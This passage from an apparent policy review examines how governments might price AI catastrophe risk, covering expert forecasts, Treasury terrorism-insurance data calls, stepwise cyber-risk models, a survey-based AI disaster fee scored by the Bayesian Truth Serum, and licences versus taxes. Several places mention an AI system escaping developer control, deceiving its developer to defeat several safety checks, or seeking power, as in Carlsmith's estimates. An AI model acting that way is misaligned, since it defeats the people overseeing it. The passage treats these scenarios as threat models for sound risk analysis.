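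Smaller disasters could eventually provide some evidence. The experts on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The superforecasters gave 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened, had a one in four chance of happening by 2031, which puts the experts' overall chance for that date at about 16%. It will be possible to score these forecasts, but they cover a wide range of losses, since 50 deaths valued at $10 million each amount to only $500 million. A record of such accidents might also be of little use in estimating the risk from a system that escapes human control.

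### Asking insurers to price imagined disasters

When there are no past losses to study, analysts can use imagined scenarios instead. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. The teams would then repeat the exercise with new stories. This method aims to overcome what the paper calls the Lucretius problem, people's tendency to judge future dangers only by past ones.

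The paper begins with a standard insurance model, in which the total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes by time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. Catastrophes occur at random at some average rate, so the expected loss per year is that rate times the average loss per catastrophe. An upfront charge would be based on this expected loss. The full version uses a Lévy process, a more general random process that allows for sudden jumps.

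Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies on history counts only the first kind. Suppose the first kind causes an expected loss of $1 billion a year, the second $4 billion, and the third $10 billion. The historical estimate is then $1 billion, and including imagined catastrophes raises it to $5 billion. When someone describes a plausible new scenario, analysts can add part of the remaining $10 billion to the estimate.

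They conclude from the model that this process gives a more complete and better calibrated estimate than history alone, under assumptions about its costs that they consider reasonable. The process works best when the writers and underwriters stay independent, when they study several kinds of risk at once, and when the stories explain what causes the disaster and what might have stopped it. Detail can also restrain fear, because a story with many specific steps may prove very unlikely once an underwriter has to give it a probability.

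These conclusions apply to a mathematical model that assumes underwriters can judge the probabilities reasonably well. The paper does not test that assumption on real AI scenarios, where estimating the probabilities is the hardest part of the problem. An underwriter who has never seen an AI system escape its developer's control has little more evidence than the experts in the 2022 tournament had.

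### How the American terrorism programme works

American insurers already price terrorism risk every year. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost them about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and they began to exclude terrorism from their policies. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) describes the current rules. Commercial insurers must offer terrorism cover, but they can choose the price, and customers can decline the cover. If officially certified attacks cost the industry more than $200 million in a year, each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its premiums from the year before. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses. The programme covers at most $100 billion of losses a year and will expire at the end of 2027 unless Congress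 renews it.

The government recovers money afterwards through a surcharge on commercial insurance customers, who may have to repay 140% of what it spent. The surcharge would be useless after a catastrophe that destroyed the insurance market.

The programme's "data call" is more relevant to AI. Every year, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers how much they would have to pay. One scenario specified the street corner, time of day and wind direction for a car bomb that spread radioactive caesium across Atlanta. The Treasury held the first data call in 2016 and made participation compulsory the next year. The U.S. Treasury's *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026) exempts insurers that earn less than $10 million in the relevant premiums, and excuses other small insurers from the question about the imaginary attack. Measured by premiums, at least 99.7% of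 the larger domestic insurers and 74.1% of the small ones answered in 2026.

The 2026 scenario was set in Ashburn, Virginia, which has many data centres. Terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel into several of them and, at about the same time, release malware against a large cloud provider. Insurers expected to lose about $14.6 billion, nearly $13 billion of it from the cyberattack. The government would have paid about $4.8 billion of the total before collecting its surcharge. The previous year's scenario, an attack in Newark, New Jersey, would have cost insurers about $1.5 billion.

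Insurers can make these estimates because they know which buildings, workers and businesses they cover. The Treasury does not ask them how likely the attack is. The expected annual loss could be $146 million if the Ashburn attack had a one in 100 chance of happening each year, or $1.5 million if the chance were one in 10,000, and insurers would give the same answers in both cases. The data call therefore provides an estimate of the loss but not its probability, and both are needed to set an upfront charge.

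It also leaves out losses that would matter a lot for AI. The Treasury has asked about liability claims only once, in 2020, because insurers find it hard to predict who would sue whom after an attack. An AI developer's legal responsibility for a disaster would be at least as hard to predict. Insured losses are also only part of the harm, since many victims have no insurance that pays out on death.

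The Treasury does use probabilities elsewhere, in computer simulations of cyberattacks. In one analysis, it applied 10,000 simulations of a self-spreading ransomware attack to the policies of 61 insurers. The average loss was $239 million a year, with a 1% chance of a loss reaching about $3.3 billion in a year and a 0.1% chance of it reaching $49 billion. Insurers would need to charge the average loss each year to cover these attacks over time, so it is very close to an upfront charge. But people who build such simulations can study real attacks, such as the WannaCry worm, which infected about 300,000 computers in 2017, while they have no comparable examples of an AI system taking control of critical infrastructure.

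Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the US government to hold a similar data call for AI catastrophes. They point out that the terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. They also argue that a compulsory exercise produces better estimates than a voluntary one because it includes nearly every insurer. More than 700 companies may have taken part in the terrorism data call in 2017, while 57 underwriting firms took part in a similar exercise at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, in 2023.

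One objection is that an AI catastrophe could be global and could set off other disasters. Carpenter and colleagues reply that insurers already study many of the same kinds of damage. An epidemic kills people in much the same way whether or not AI helped to design the pathogen. They add that terrorism seemed uninsurable in late 2001 and now has a thriving insurance market. The first reply is convincing about the size of a loss, at least when the catastrophe resembles something familiar. The second is weaker. Terrorism insurers can rely on the government to share their losses and owe nothing beyond the $100 billion limit, so the market's success does not show that they can estimate the probability of a much larger attack.

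A data call for AI would still be worth a few million dollars a year. Its estimates could replace crude assumptions about damage, such as 20 years of world output, at least for disasters well short of extinction. Insurers could also estimate probabilities, and comparing their answers over several years would show whether they had any consistent view. Prices of catastrophe bonds, which lose investors money if a disaster happens, might one day provide another estimate.

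### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

Experts may find it easier to estimate the chance of each step towards a catastrophe than the chance of the catastrophe itself. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this idea to criminals who use AI for hacking. It multiplies together the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the harm from a successful attack.

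Suppose that without AI, 100 groups would each attack twice a year, with a 5% chance of success and $50 million of damage from each successful attack. The expected loss is 100 × 2 × 5% × $50 million, or $500 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 150, the attacks to three a year each and the chance of success to 8%, the expected loss rises to $1.8 billion a year. AI therefore adds $1.3 billion a year in expected harm, and a charge should be based on that amount.

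The researchers first estimate the risk without AI from case studies and records of past attacks. They then link each factor to a measure of what an AI system can do, such as a test score. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated these links for one scenario, and the researchers also tried using language models to produce estimates on a larger scale, with one expert checking for implausible values. Each estimate is a range instead of a single number. A computer draws a value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to estimate how likely different losses are.

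This approach has a large advantage over the forecasting tournaments because it can give different results for different AI systems. If a developer adds a safeguard that halves the success rate of attacks, the estimated harm falls, and the developer's bill could fall too. Other researchers have started to connect test results to particular dangers. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes work by Murray and Righetti. Murray asks experts to turn test scores into the probability that an attacker can complete one step of a cyberattack. Righetti combines history, expert opinion and forecasts to estimate how much an AI system's abilities add to the risk of bioterrorism.

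Errors can still be large. If each of the four factors is double its true value, the final estimate is 16 times too high. If the errors are unrelated, some cancel out, and the typical error is closer to fourfold. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) warns of three other problems. A model that follows particular routes to disaster will miss some that experts might have allowed for in an overall guess. Experts who estimate different steps may have different situations in mind, so that the combined result describes a situation that could not occur. Adding steps can also quickly make the work prohibitively expensive.

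Multiplying probabilities is especially risky when one event can defeat several safeguards. If three safeguards each have a 1% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, all three will fail together one time in a million. The failures at the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011 were not independent, because an earthquake cut the power supply and also caused the tsunami that flooded the backup generators. Similarly, an AI system that could deceive its developer might use that one ability to get past several safety checks. Even specialists can reach very different answers with models that break a risk into steps, as they did in a dispute over research on dangerous pathogens.

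The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the approach to AI systems that seek power against their developers' wishes. He gave a 65% chance that it would be possible and affordable to build capable enough systems by 2070, and an 80% chance that there would then be strong incentives to use them. He gave a 40% chance that harmless versions would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still looked attractive, and a 65% chance that some systems in use would then seek power in ways that caused great damage, for example more than $1 trillion. Multiplying these gives about 14%. After allowing for the chance that people would regain control, he put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 5%.

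Small changes to Carlsmith's probabilities have a large effect on the result. If each of the four were ten percentage points higher, the 14% would become 25%, and if each were ten points lower, it would become 6%. Few people could defend an estimate of 65% against someone who thought it was 55%. Carlsmith's steps are useful to a regulator because they show where people disagree, but he had no past cases on which to base his estimates. Stepwise models are better supported for cyberattacks, where past crimes have left plenty of evidence.

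Some researchers would avoid exact probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes a proposal with nine bands of likelihood and six levels of harm, the highest being a global catastrophe. A government could set a fee for each combination. This would reflect how little anyone knows, but a developer would save nothing by becoming safer unless it reached a lower band.

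### Is a rough charge better than none?

Charging nothing also relies on an estimate, because it is right only if developers impose no expected harm on others. Even the sceptics in the 2023 project did not believe that, and their estimate of 0.12% implies a charge of $33 billion a year. The question is whether a government that is likely to be wrong by a factor of ten or more would do better than one that charges nothing.

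The developer in the worked example has $100 billion in assets and could cause a $10 trillion disaster. The table gives the results, in billions of dollars, if the government's estimate is wrong by the same factor at every level of care. The last column adds the cost of care to the expected harm.

| Charge | Spent on care | Risk left | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% | 100 |
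| 100 times too low | 0 | 1% | 100 |
| 10 times too low | 3.4 | 0.18% | 21.7 |
| Correct | 7.8 | 0.02% | 9.8 |
| 10 times too high | 12.4 | 0.002% | 12.6 |

A charge that is ten times too high or too low is far better than no charge, because it still gives the developer a strong reason to remove most of the risk. A charge that is 100 times too low achieves nothing. If a government could be wrong by that much, guessing high would be safer here than guessing low.

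That advice changes if half of the original 1% risk would remain whatever anyone did. The correct charge is then about $51 billion, and a charge ten times too high is about $500 billion, which the developer cannot pay. Suppose its project would earn $200 billion. With no charge, the developer would go ahead carelessly and cause $100 billion of expected harm, so society's expected gain would be $100 billion. With the excessive charge, the developer would abandon the project and society would gain nothing. A charge that is too high can therefore be worse than none, while one ten times too low would still make the developer take some care.

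A rough charge is easiest to defend if it starts near the lower estimates and rises as evidence accumulates. It also has to fall when a developer actually becomes safer. A regulator can make that reduction correctly even if it is wrong about the overall danger, as long as it can tell which of two systems is more dangerous and roughly by how much. Expert forecasts could set the total, and stepwise models could determine how much each precaution takes off a developer's bill. If the regulator measures the wrong things, such as the length of a developer's safety documents, developers will spend money on those instead, and even a perfect forecast of the total risk would not make the charge useful.

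## How would a fee set by surveying experts work?

The most detailed plan for charging AI developers in advance is the AI Disaster Insurance Program, an indemnity programme that Trout proposed in 2024. It would set the fee by surveying experts, some of whom would work for the developers that pay it. Trout includes them because they know things about their systems that a government agency would struggle to find out. But they could save their employers money by saying that the systems are safe, so he would pay respondents through the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method meant to make honesty profitable even when nobody can check the answers.

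### From a training run to a bill

Every developer that trains a model above a threshold of effective compute would have to join. Compute is the number of arithmetic steps that training takes. Effective compute multiplies that number by a factor for the efficiency of the training method. If a new method needs a quarter of the arithmetic to get the same result, a run of 10²⁶ steps with that method counts as 4 × 10²⁶. Without this factor, developers could build more and more capable models below the threshold as their methods improved. Trout would have a government agency estimate the factor, but he does not specify the threshold.

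Developers would pay a fee for each training run. A department such as Homeland Security would first put a dollar value on each kind of disaster. Surveyed experts would then estimate how likely a model trained with a given amount of effective compute is to cause each disaster within a set period. Trout does not give a formula, but the natural fee is the total expected harm from all the disasters. For example, the department might value a long failure of the power grid at $500 billion and an engineered pandemic at $10 trillion. If experts gave these disasters probabilities of 0.5% and 0.01% for a run of 10²⁷ operations, the developer would owe $2.5 billion plus $1 billion, or $3.5 billion. If they gave probabilities of 0.1% and 0.001% for a run a tenth as large, the developer would owe $600 million.

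The government would repeat the survey at regular intervals, perhaps every year, and keep the fee scale fixed between surveys, so developers would know the fee for a training run before starting it. Only developers that took part in the latest survey could train a new frontier model, and those that had answered several in a row might get a small discount. Trout would also make developers strictly and exclusively liable, so victims would not have to prove negligence and could not sue anyone else. In return for the fee, the government would cover the losses. The programme would expire on a set date or shift more of the risk back to developers as they became able to bear it.

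Trout wants the fee to show developers which risks to reduce, and he mentions individual fees. But his sample question covers only compute, and a charge on compute alone does not reward precautions. If five developers train models of the same size and the experts answer for a typical one, a developer that halves its own risk lowers the average by a tenth. After the next survey it would save a tenth of its fee, and its four rivals would save the same amount without doing anything. To reward care properly, the government would have to ask about each developer or each safeguard. With five developers, four sizes of model and six kinds of disaster, that makes 120 questions, each needing enough people who know something about it.

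Charging by the training run is also crude. A developer would pay the same for a model that it tests and deletes as for one that it releases to a billion people. Further training could make a model more dangerous, and the developer would pay nothing for the added risk unless the government counted that training as a new run. But unlike a tax on sales, a fee charged this early covers dangers that arise before a model goes on sale, such as theft of the model or its escape during testing.

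### Paying for surprisingly common answers

The usual way to reward forecasters is to compare their forecasts with what happens. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), which reviews more than 25 alternatives, explains why this fails for catastrophes. An expert who can collect the money only if the world survives earns the most by saying the risk is zero. The Bayesian Truth Serum (Prelec, 2004) avoids this problem by comparing experts' answers with each other, so the government can pay them as soon as the survey closes.

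Each respondent picks an answer to a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the respondents will pick each answer. Everyone who picked a particular answer receives its information score:

information score = ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the average is a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n predictions. If 30% of respondents choose an answer and the average prediction was 15%, the answer's score is ln 2, or about 0.69. If 10% choose it and the average prediction was 20%, its score is about −0.69. Respondents also receive a score for the accuracy of their predictions. A perfect prediction scores zero, and any other prediction scores less than zero.

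*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) uses the example of tax returns to explain why this should reward honesty. People who exaggerate their deductions tend to think exaggeration is common, while honest taxpayers tend to think it is rare. Each person therefore expects the group to underestimate how many others are like them, which makes their own true answer seem the most likely to be surprisingly common.

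The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose the government asks whether the risk of some disaster is above 1%. Before looking into it, all the experts think two situations are equally likely. In the first, the evidence is worrying and 60% of them will conclude that the answer is yes. In the second, it is reassuring and only 20% will. An expert who concludes yes now thinks there is a 75% chance that the first situation is the real one, and predicts that 50% of the others will say yes. An expert who concludes no predicts 33%. If everyone else is honest, each kind of expert can expect these information scores.

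| The expert's real view | Expected score for saying yes | Expected score for saying no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| No | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both kinds of expert do better by telling the truth, and the government can strengthen the incentive by paying more for each point.

### When is honesty the best policy?

Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying if everyone else tells the truth. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) lists four assumptions behind the proof. The respondents must share the same beliefs before seeing any private evidence. Those beliefs must treat the respondents as interchangeable, so it makes no difference who saw which evidence. Once the truth is known, one respondent's evidence must reveal nothing more about another's. The group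 must also be large enough that a single answer hardly changes the totals.

AI experts fit these assumptions poorly. The two sides in the 2022 forecasting tournament argued for months and barely changed their views, which suggests they started with very different beliefs. Experts also read the same papers and talk to each other, so their evidence overlaps. For some questions the group would be small, because few people understand both AI and engineered pathogens. Lehmann describes versions of the serum that work with two or three people, but some work only for yes-or-no questions. The original allows several answers but not an exact probability, so the government would have to offer ranges such as 0.1% to 1%, and the fee could jump tenfold from one range to the next.

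There are also other equilibria. If every respondent swapped yes and no, they would all score the same as if they had answered honestly, because the formula depends only on the shares. That swap is far-fetched, but a more realistic danger is that respondents make a habit of choosing the lowest range. If everyone does so and predicts that everyone will, they each score ln 1, which is zero. Respondents would score more on average by being honest, but for a developer the lower fee could easily make up the difference.

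### What the experiments found

Weaver and Prelec knew that real surveys were unlikely to meet the truth serum's assumptions, so they tested whether it works anyway. They showed 133 people a list of 72 names and terms, a third of them invented, and asked which ones they recognised. People who received 10 cents for every item they claimed to know claimed 42% of the invented ones. People who received the same 10 cents but could also win $25 for a high truth-serum score claimed only 14%, less than the 20% claimed by people with neither incentive. The researchers had set the payments so that honesty was worth more, $8.33 on average compared with about $4.17 for claiming to know everything.

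Trout cites this study in support of his plan. But Weaver and Prelec told participants that the scoring rewarded honesty, and Lehmann found that most tests of the serum do the same. These tests show that people become more truthful when a researcher assures them that honesty pays, which might happen whatever the formula. Weaver and Prelec also tried the payments on 27 people without any explanation. These people claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on, so they seem to have learned from the payments. Over the whole survey they claimed 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% for an earlier group on flat pay and 13% for a group that had heard the explanation.

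An assurance would not be enough for an AI company, which could hire economists to study the formula. Lehmann describes an experiment with a related method, peer prediction, in which researchers showed participants exactly what each combination of answers would pay. The participants soon coordinated on false answers that paid better and ended up less truthful than people who received a flat fee.

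More recent tests of the serum have been discouraging. Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), in *Taking a Closer Look at the Bayesian Truth Serum*, found no significant difference between the answers of people paid through the serum and those of people on flat pay. Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, asked 877 people whether they agreed with ten statements that many would be embarrassed to endorse, such as that some groups of people are inferior to others. They expected people paid through the serum to agree more, but those people agreed less, scoring about 23 on average on a scale from 10 to 50, compared with 25 under ordinary pay. The participants may have been trying to please the researchers, or the honest answers may have been less prejudiced than the researchers assumed. Nobody could earn a bonus of more than £1, so the result is weak evidence about payments of millions of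 dollars, but it does make the 2013 findings look less dependable.

The study closest to a developer's situation took place in the Indian city of Amravati. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, asked owners of small businesses to rank themselves and their neighbours on measures such as profits. When owners believed their rankings would help decide who received $100 grants, the correlation between the rankings and actual outcomes fell by 30% to 34%. Hussam and colleagues then paid some owners through a variant of the serum. The payments made owners' rankings of their neighbours much more accurate and reduced favouritism towards family and close friends, but did little to make their rankings of themselves more accurate. Roth and Rigol (2016), in *Paying for the Truth*, had already found that honest answers earned the most under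 this variant, given what respondents believed about each other. Developers might therefore give useful answers about their rivals' systems, but a government should put little trust in what they say about their own.

Simpler methods may have better prospects. Lehmann reports a trial of reciprocal scoring, a method similar to the one the 2022 tournament used for its long-term questions. The researchers gave ten forecasting tasks to 1,284 people and told some of them that they would earn the most by matching the predictions of superforecasters. These people were about as accurate as those whose pay depended on the real outcomes, and more accurate than those on flat pay. But they probably trusted the superforecasters to be close to the truth, and many experts do not trust them on AI extinction risk. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend any of these methods for policy.

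### Would developers tell the truth?

Trout accepts that developers will want to understate the risk and will expect each other to do so. One of his remedies is to pay enough for honesty that lying isn't worthwhile, but the payments would have to be enormous. If a developer owes $2 billion and one false answer would cut its bill by 1%, the lie is worth $20 million. In the example above, an expert who thinks the risk is over 1% loses about 0.30 points by denying it, so each point would have to be worth at least $66 million. At that price, there is still a one in four chance that the evidence turns out to be reassuring and an honest expert loses about $39 million. A large company could take that gamble but a university professor could not, so independent experts would need a separate contest with much smaller stakes.

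Trout's other option is to ignore a developer's answer when calculating its own fee. Developers would all pay less if they all understated the risk, but each could gain an advantage by giving higher answers that raise its rivals' fees. Ignoring a developer's own answer therefore removes one reason to understate the risk but creates a reason to exaggerate it, and the developer has no incentive to stop at its true estimate. Developers also have reasons unrelated to the fee to understate the risk, since a written estimate that a company's model could kill a million people might come up in a lawsuit or frighten investors. Lehmann notes that the methods he reviews assume that respondents don't care what happens to their answers, and that different methods are needed for people who do.

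Most of the respondents would be independent experts, so that everyone could expect an honest majority. This is probably Trout's best safeguard, but the more outsiders there are, the less the developers' private knowledge affects the result, and that knowledge was the reason for surveying developers. Truly independent experts may also be hard to find. Some people who study AI risk hold shares in AI companies or hope to work for one. Others do safety research, which Trout would fund with the fees, so they would gain from a high estimate. An expert who wants AI development to slow down might care more about raising the fee than about earning a bonus.

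Trout would also fine developers heavily for colluding and give modest rewards to whistleblowers. These measures could deter a secret agreement, but five companies with the same interest in low fees may not need one. Each could give a low answer, expecting the others to do the same, and a whistleblower would have no meeting or message to report.

### Honest answers can still be wrong

The serum is designed to reveal what people believe, but they may all be making the same mistake. Weaver and Prelec's second experiment included the invented term "interjunction". Among participants who were paid for honesty and had no reason to exaggerate, 54% claimed to recognise it, probably because it looks like "interjection". AI experts could also be sincerely wrong, for example if most of them relied on one influential paper that contained an error.

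The serum may also fail to reward the most valuable information. An engineer might find in an internal test that her company's model can design a new pathogen, when nobody outside the company has any hint of this. She learns a lot about the danger from the test but nothing about how other people will answer. Each possible answer therefore has the same expected score as before, and she earns nothing extra by revealing what she knows. The serum can reward her only if other respondents have evidence of the same danger, perhaps because rival companies have run similar tests.

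The serum works only if people base their predictions on their own knowledge of the subject, so Trout would forbid participants to poll experts just before the government does. But if the survey were repeated, last year's fees would show roughly what the experts thought then, and research groups already publish surveys on similar questions. If everyone predicts 30% for an answer because 30% chose it last time, and 31% choose it, the score is only about 0.03. Respondents would then earn the most by guessing how opinion had shifted during the year, whether because of new evidence or fashion.

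The government would also have to combine the experts' answers into a single probability. If nine experts say 0.01% and one says 10%, the median is 0.01% and the mean is about 1%, so the choice between them changes the fee a hundredfold. The median makes it harder for one extreme answer to distort the fee. But if each of the ten is equally likely to be right, the mean gives the correct expected harm.

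Choice-matching, which Lehmann also reviews, would tie experts' pay to some checkable facts. The government would ask each expert a long-term question whose answer nobody can check and a short-term one whose answer can soon be checked. An expert's pay would depend partly on their own short-term accuracy and partly on that of everyone who gave the same long-term answer. Experts would then expect to earn the most by giving their real long-term view, provided they think the people who share it make the best short-term forecasts. The tournament results weaken the grounds for that belief, since accuracy on the first 38 questions had no correlation with how much long-term danger people saw.

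These problems are smaller for narrower questions. Many security specialists have some evidence about whether a particular safeguard makes cyberattacks less likely to succeed, and their evidence comes from different sources. A survey could combine this evidence and help decide how much the safeguard should reduce a developer's fee. For extinction, paying people by the serum would add little to existing forecasts.

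### What is the government's promise worth?

The indemnity would be worth less to developers than the fee they pay for it. In the earlier example, a developer that takes no care expects to lose only $1 billion, so the indemnity is worth about that much to it, but the fee for the full expected harm would be $100 billion. No developer would choose to buy the indemnity at that price, which is why Trout has to make the programme compulsory.

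The promise matters more to victims, if the government can keep it. A $10 trillion disaster would cost about a third of what the United States produces in a year. The government could borrow some of that, but it would have to borrow during the catastrophe. It would have no large reserve, because under Trout's proposal it would spend the fees as they came in. For existential risks, which no government could compensate, the developer would pay a tax and receive nothing in exchange.

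The promise could even make developers less careful than they would be with no programme, a problem economists call moral hazard. In the same example, a developer worth $1 trillion would spend $3.2 billion on care even if it were charged nothing, because it has so much to lose. If the government covered all of its losses and its fee depended only on compute, it would have no financial reason to spend anything on care. The government could prevent this by covering only the losses that a developer cannot pay itself, or by lowering the fee when the developer takes precautions.

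Developers may expect the government to rescue them even if it promises nothing, so withholding a promise does not solve the problem. In his December 2025 article, Trout uses "charity hazard" to describe how the prospect of a bailout or subsidy limits what a company expects to lose. A company that expects free help has even less reason to be careful than one that pays a risk-based price for cover. This is an argument for charging developers whether or not the government formally insures them.

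By then, however, Trout preferred a private insurer. He recommends a law that would require a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, which is an insurer that its customers own. The law would bar each developer from setting up its own insurer. A specialised insurer could inspect developers, refuse to cover them, and lower a developer's premium when it became safer, without waiting for an annual survey. The members of a mutual would also have a reason to watch each other, since each would help pay for the others' accidents. But the members' own money limits what a mutual can pay. Five developers worth $100 billion each could cover at most 5% of a $10 trillion disaster, and premiums based only on the losses they could cover would leave the other 95% of the harm uncharged.

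## Does a charge work when developers and regulators disagree about the danger?

A developer may understate the danger of its systems because it honestly believes they are safe. An upfront charge can still deter it from releasing them. Suppose a new system would earn its developer $10 billion. The government expects the system to do $12 billion of harm to other people, and the developer expects only $4 billion. If the developer has to pay for harm after it happens, it expects a profit of $6 billion and releases the system. If it has to pay the government's estimate beforehand, it would lose $2 billion, so it does not release the system, even though it thinks the charge is three times too high.

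Disagreement is therefore a reason to prefer upfront charges to damages. It is less clearly a reason to prefer them to licences, which a government can refuse to grant. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) presents a model in which the government does better by limiting the release of a new system, and then approving or withdrawing it, than by taxing each copy.

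### An optimistic developer

The model has one developer and two periods, the short run and the long run. In the first period, the developer can release its system to everyone or only to a group of testers. Each copy brings in revenue but does a little harm to every household, including those that don't use the system. Nobody knows how much harm, and the developer expects less than everyone else does. A limited release may reveal more about the harm, and more testers make this more likely. In the second period, the developer either releases the system to everyone or withdraws it.

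In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model to learn about its risks, under the name Project Glasswing. When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented the paper, many people doubted that a company would do this.

An after-the-fact charge equal to the actual harm gives the best result if the developer and society expect the same harm. The developer's expected profit then matches the expected gain to society, so the developer tests, releases and withdraws the system when society would want it to. If the developer expects less harm than society does, it releases too much. A developer that expected no harm would release anything, however large the damages, because it would not expect to pay them.

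An upfront charge based on society's estimate solves most of this problem, but the developer may also underestimate the harm to itself. Suppose half of the $12 billion in expected harm would fall on the developer, which expects to suffer only $2 billion. If the government charges $6 billion for the harm to others, the developer still expects to gain $10 billion − $6 billion − $2 billion = $2 billion, so it releases a system that society expects to do more harm than good. The government can correct for this by adding the $4 billion by which the developer underestimates its own losses, which raises the charge to $10 billion. The developer would then expect to lose $2 billion by releasing the system.

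This correction gives the developer a reason to feign pessimism. If it claims to be as worried as everyone else, the government charges it only $6 billion. Under a survey-based fee, developers gain by feigning optimism, because their answers help set the estimate of the harm. With the correction, the government already has its own estimate and asks about the developer's beliefs only to decide how much more to charge an optimist.

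The example exaggerates this part of the problem. In the model, the developer suffers no more from the harm than one household does. In a country of 100 million households, the correction would add at most one part in 100 million to the bill, so the developer would save almost nothing by hiding its beliefs.

Optimism about tests matters far more. Suppose a test could show that a system is safe, which would make the system worth $10 billion. If society puts the chance of that result at 20%, the information is worth $2 billion to it. A developer that puts the chance at 70% values the same information at $7 billion, so it will test on too many people even if it has to pay for the harm that the test might do. If quadrupling the number of people doubles the chance of learning something, this developer would choose about 12 times as many as society would want. The government could raise the charge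 to correct for this too, but only if it knew how optimistic the developer was, which the developer would have a strong reason to hide.

Guerreiro and colleagues then ask what a government should do if it cannot find out, and compare the best tax per copy with a limit on the number of copies. In the second period, the two work equally well. If the evidence is reassuring, the government removes the tax or the limit. If it is worrying, the government takes all the revenue or orders the developer to withdraw the system.

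In the first period, a limit on the number of testers works better than a tax. The government has to set the tax rate without knowing which kind of developer it faces, so some developers will test on too many people and others on too few. With a limit, the government doesn't need to know what developers believe. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society and wants at least as many testers as society does, so if the government sets the limit at the best number, they will all test on that many people. The model leaves out developers more cautious than the government, who could test on fewer people than the limit allows.

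This result counts against taxes less than the paper's abstract suggests. The best tax leads to the right decision about full release and gets only the size of the test wrong, and only because the rate is the same for every copy. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues describe a tax that works as well as the limit. The developer pays nothing if it sells the approved number of copies, and loses at least all of its revenue if it sells any other number. No developer would choose to pay this tax, so it is effectively a licence.

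### When a release is permanent or the developer can't pay

Testing a system on a limited group helps only if the government can still withdraw it. The government can do this while the developer runs the system on its own computers, but not once the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), because anyone can keep a copy. The government also could not withdraw a system that escaped during the test.

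If release is permanent, the best policy in the model is to allow systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbid all others. An upfront charge based on society's estimate of the harm would lead to almost exactly the same decisions, because there would be no test whose value an optimistic developer could overestimate. Licences therefore lose their advantage over charges when release is permanent, and these are the cases that matter most for catastrophes.

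A small trial may also miss the danger. If one user in a million would try to make a biological weapon, a trial with 10,000 users has about a 1% chance of including such a person. Developers can instead hire experts to look for dangerous abilities (red-teaming), but Guerreiro and colleagues leave this out of their model for simplicity.

The main model also assumes that the developer can pay any charge. Another appendix instead limits its payment in each period to its revenue from that period. After-the-fact charges then fail even if everyone agrees about the danger, because the developer is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay what it would owe. An upfront charge still leads to the right decision about full release. If revenue is $10 billion and the expected harm is $12 billion, the government can collect only $10 billion, but that takes all the developer's revenue and leaves it no reason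 to go ahead.

The upfront charge fails for tests, however. In this version of the model, the developer can pay only out of the test's revenue, so if a test earns $1 billion and does $3 billion of expected harm, the government can collect only $1 billion. The developer then pays nothing extra for the information it gains, and it tests on too many people. A limit on the number of testers still works. A real developer also has assets, so a government could often collect more than the model allows.

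Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by society's beliefs, which may be wrong. If the optimistic developer is right and its system would do only $4 billion of harm, a $12 billion charge blocks a project that would have made society $6 billion better off. A regulator with the same mistaken estimate would also refuse a licence. Some of a developer's optimism may come from knowing its system better than the regulator does. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that after-the-fact charges work well when developers are much better informed, disagreement is small, and the law can make them pay, but the last condition fails for a large catastrophe.

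### Is it better to set a price or a limit?

Weitzman pointed out in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that a government that knew everything could get the same result by taxing a harmful activity or by limiting it. The choice matters when the government does not know how much it costs companies to cut back. A tax sets what companies pay for each unit of the activity, but the government can't be sure how much of it they will do. A limit sets the most they can do, but the government doesn't know what it will cost them to comply.

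His main result, in simplified notation, is

advantage of a tax over a limit = σ² × (c − b) ÷ 2c²

Here σ² measures how wrong the government may be about the cost of holding back, c is how fast that cost rises with each further step, and b is how fast the benefit of each further step falls. A tax is better than a limit if c is larger than b, and worse if c is smaller.

Suppose a developer is choosing the scale of a new system. The government expects that at scale q, one more unit will be worth 200 − q to the developer, in millions of dollars. The true value is equally likely to be $20 million higher or $20 million lower. If every unit does $100 million of harm, a tax of $100 million per unit leads the developer to stop at 120 if the value is higher and at 80 if it is lower, which is best for society in both cases. A limit of 100 would be too strict in the first case and too loose in the second,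 and would cost society $200 million either way.

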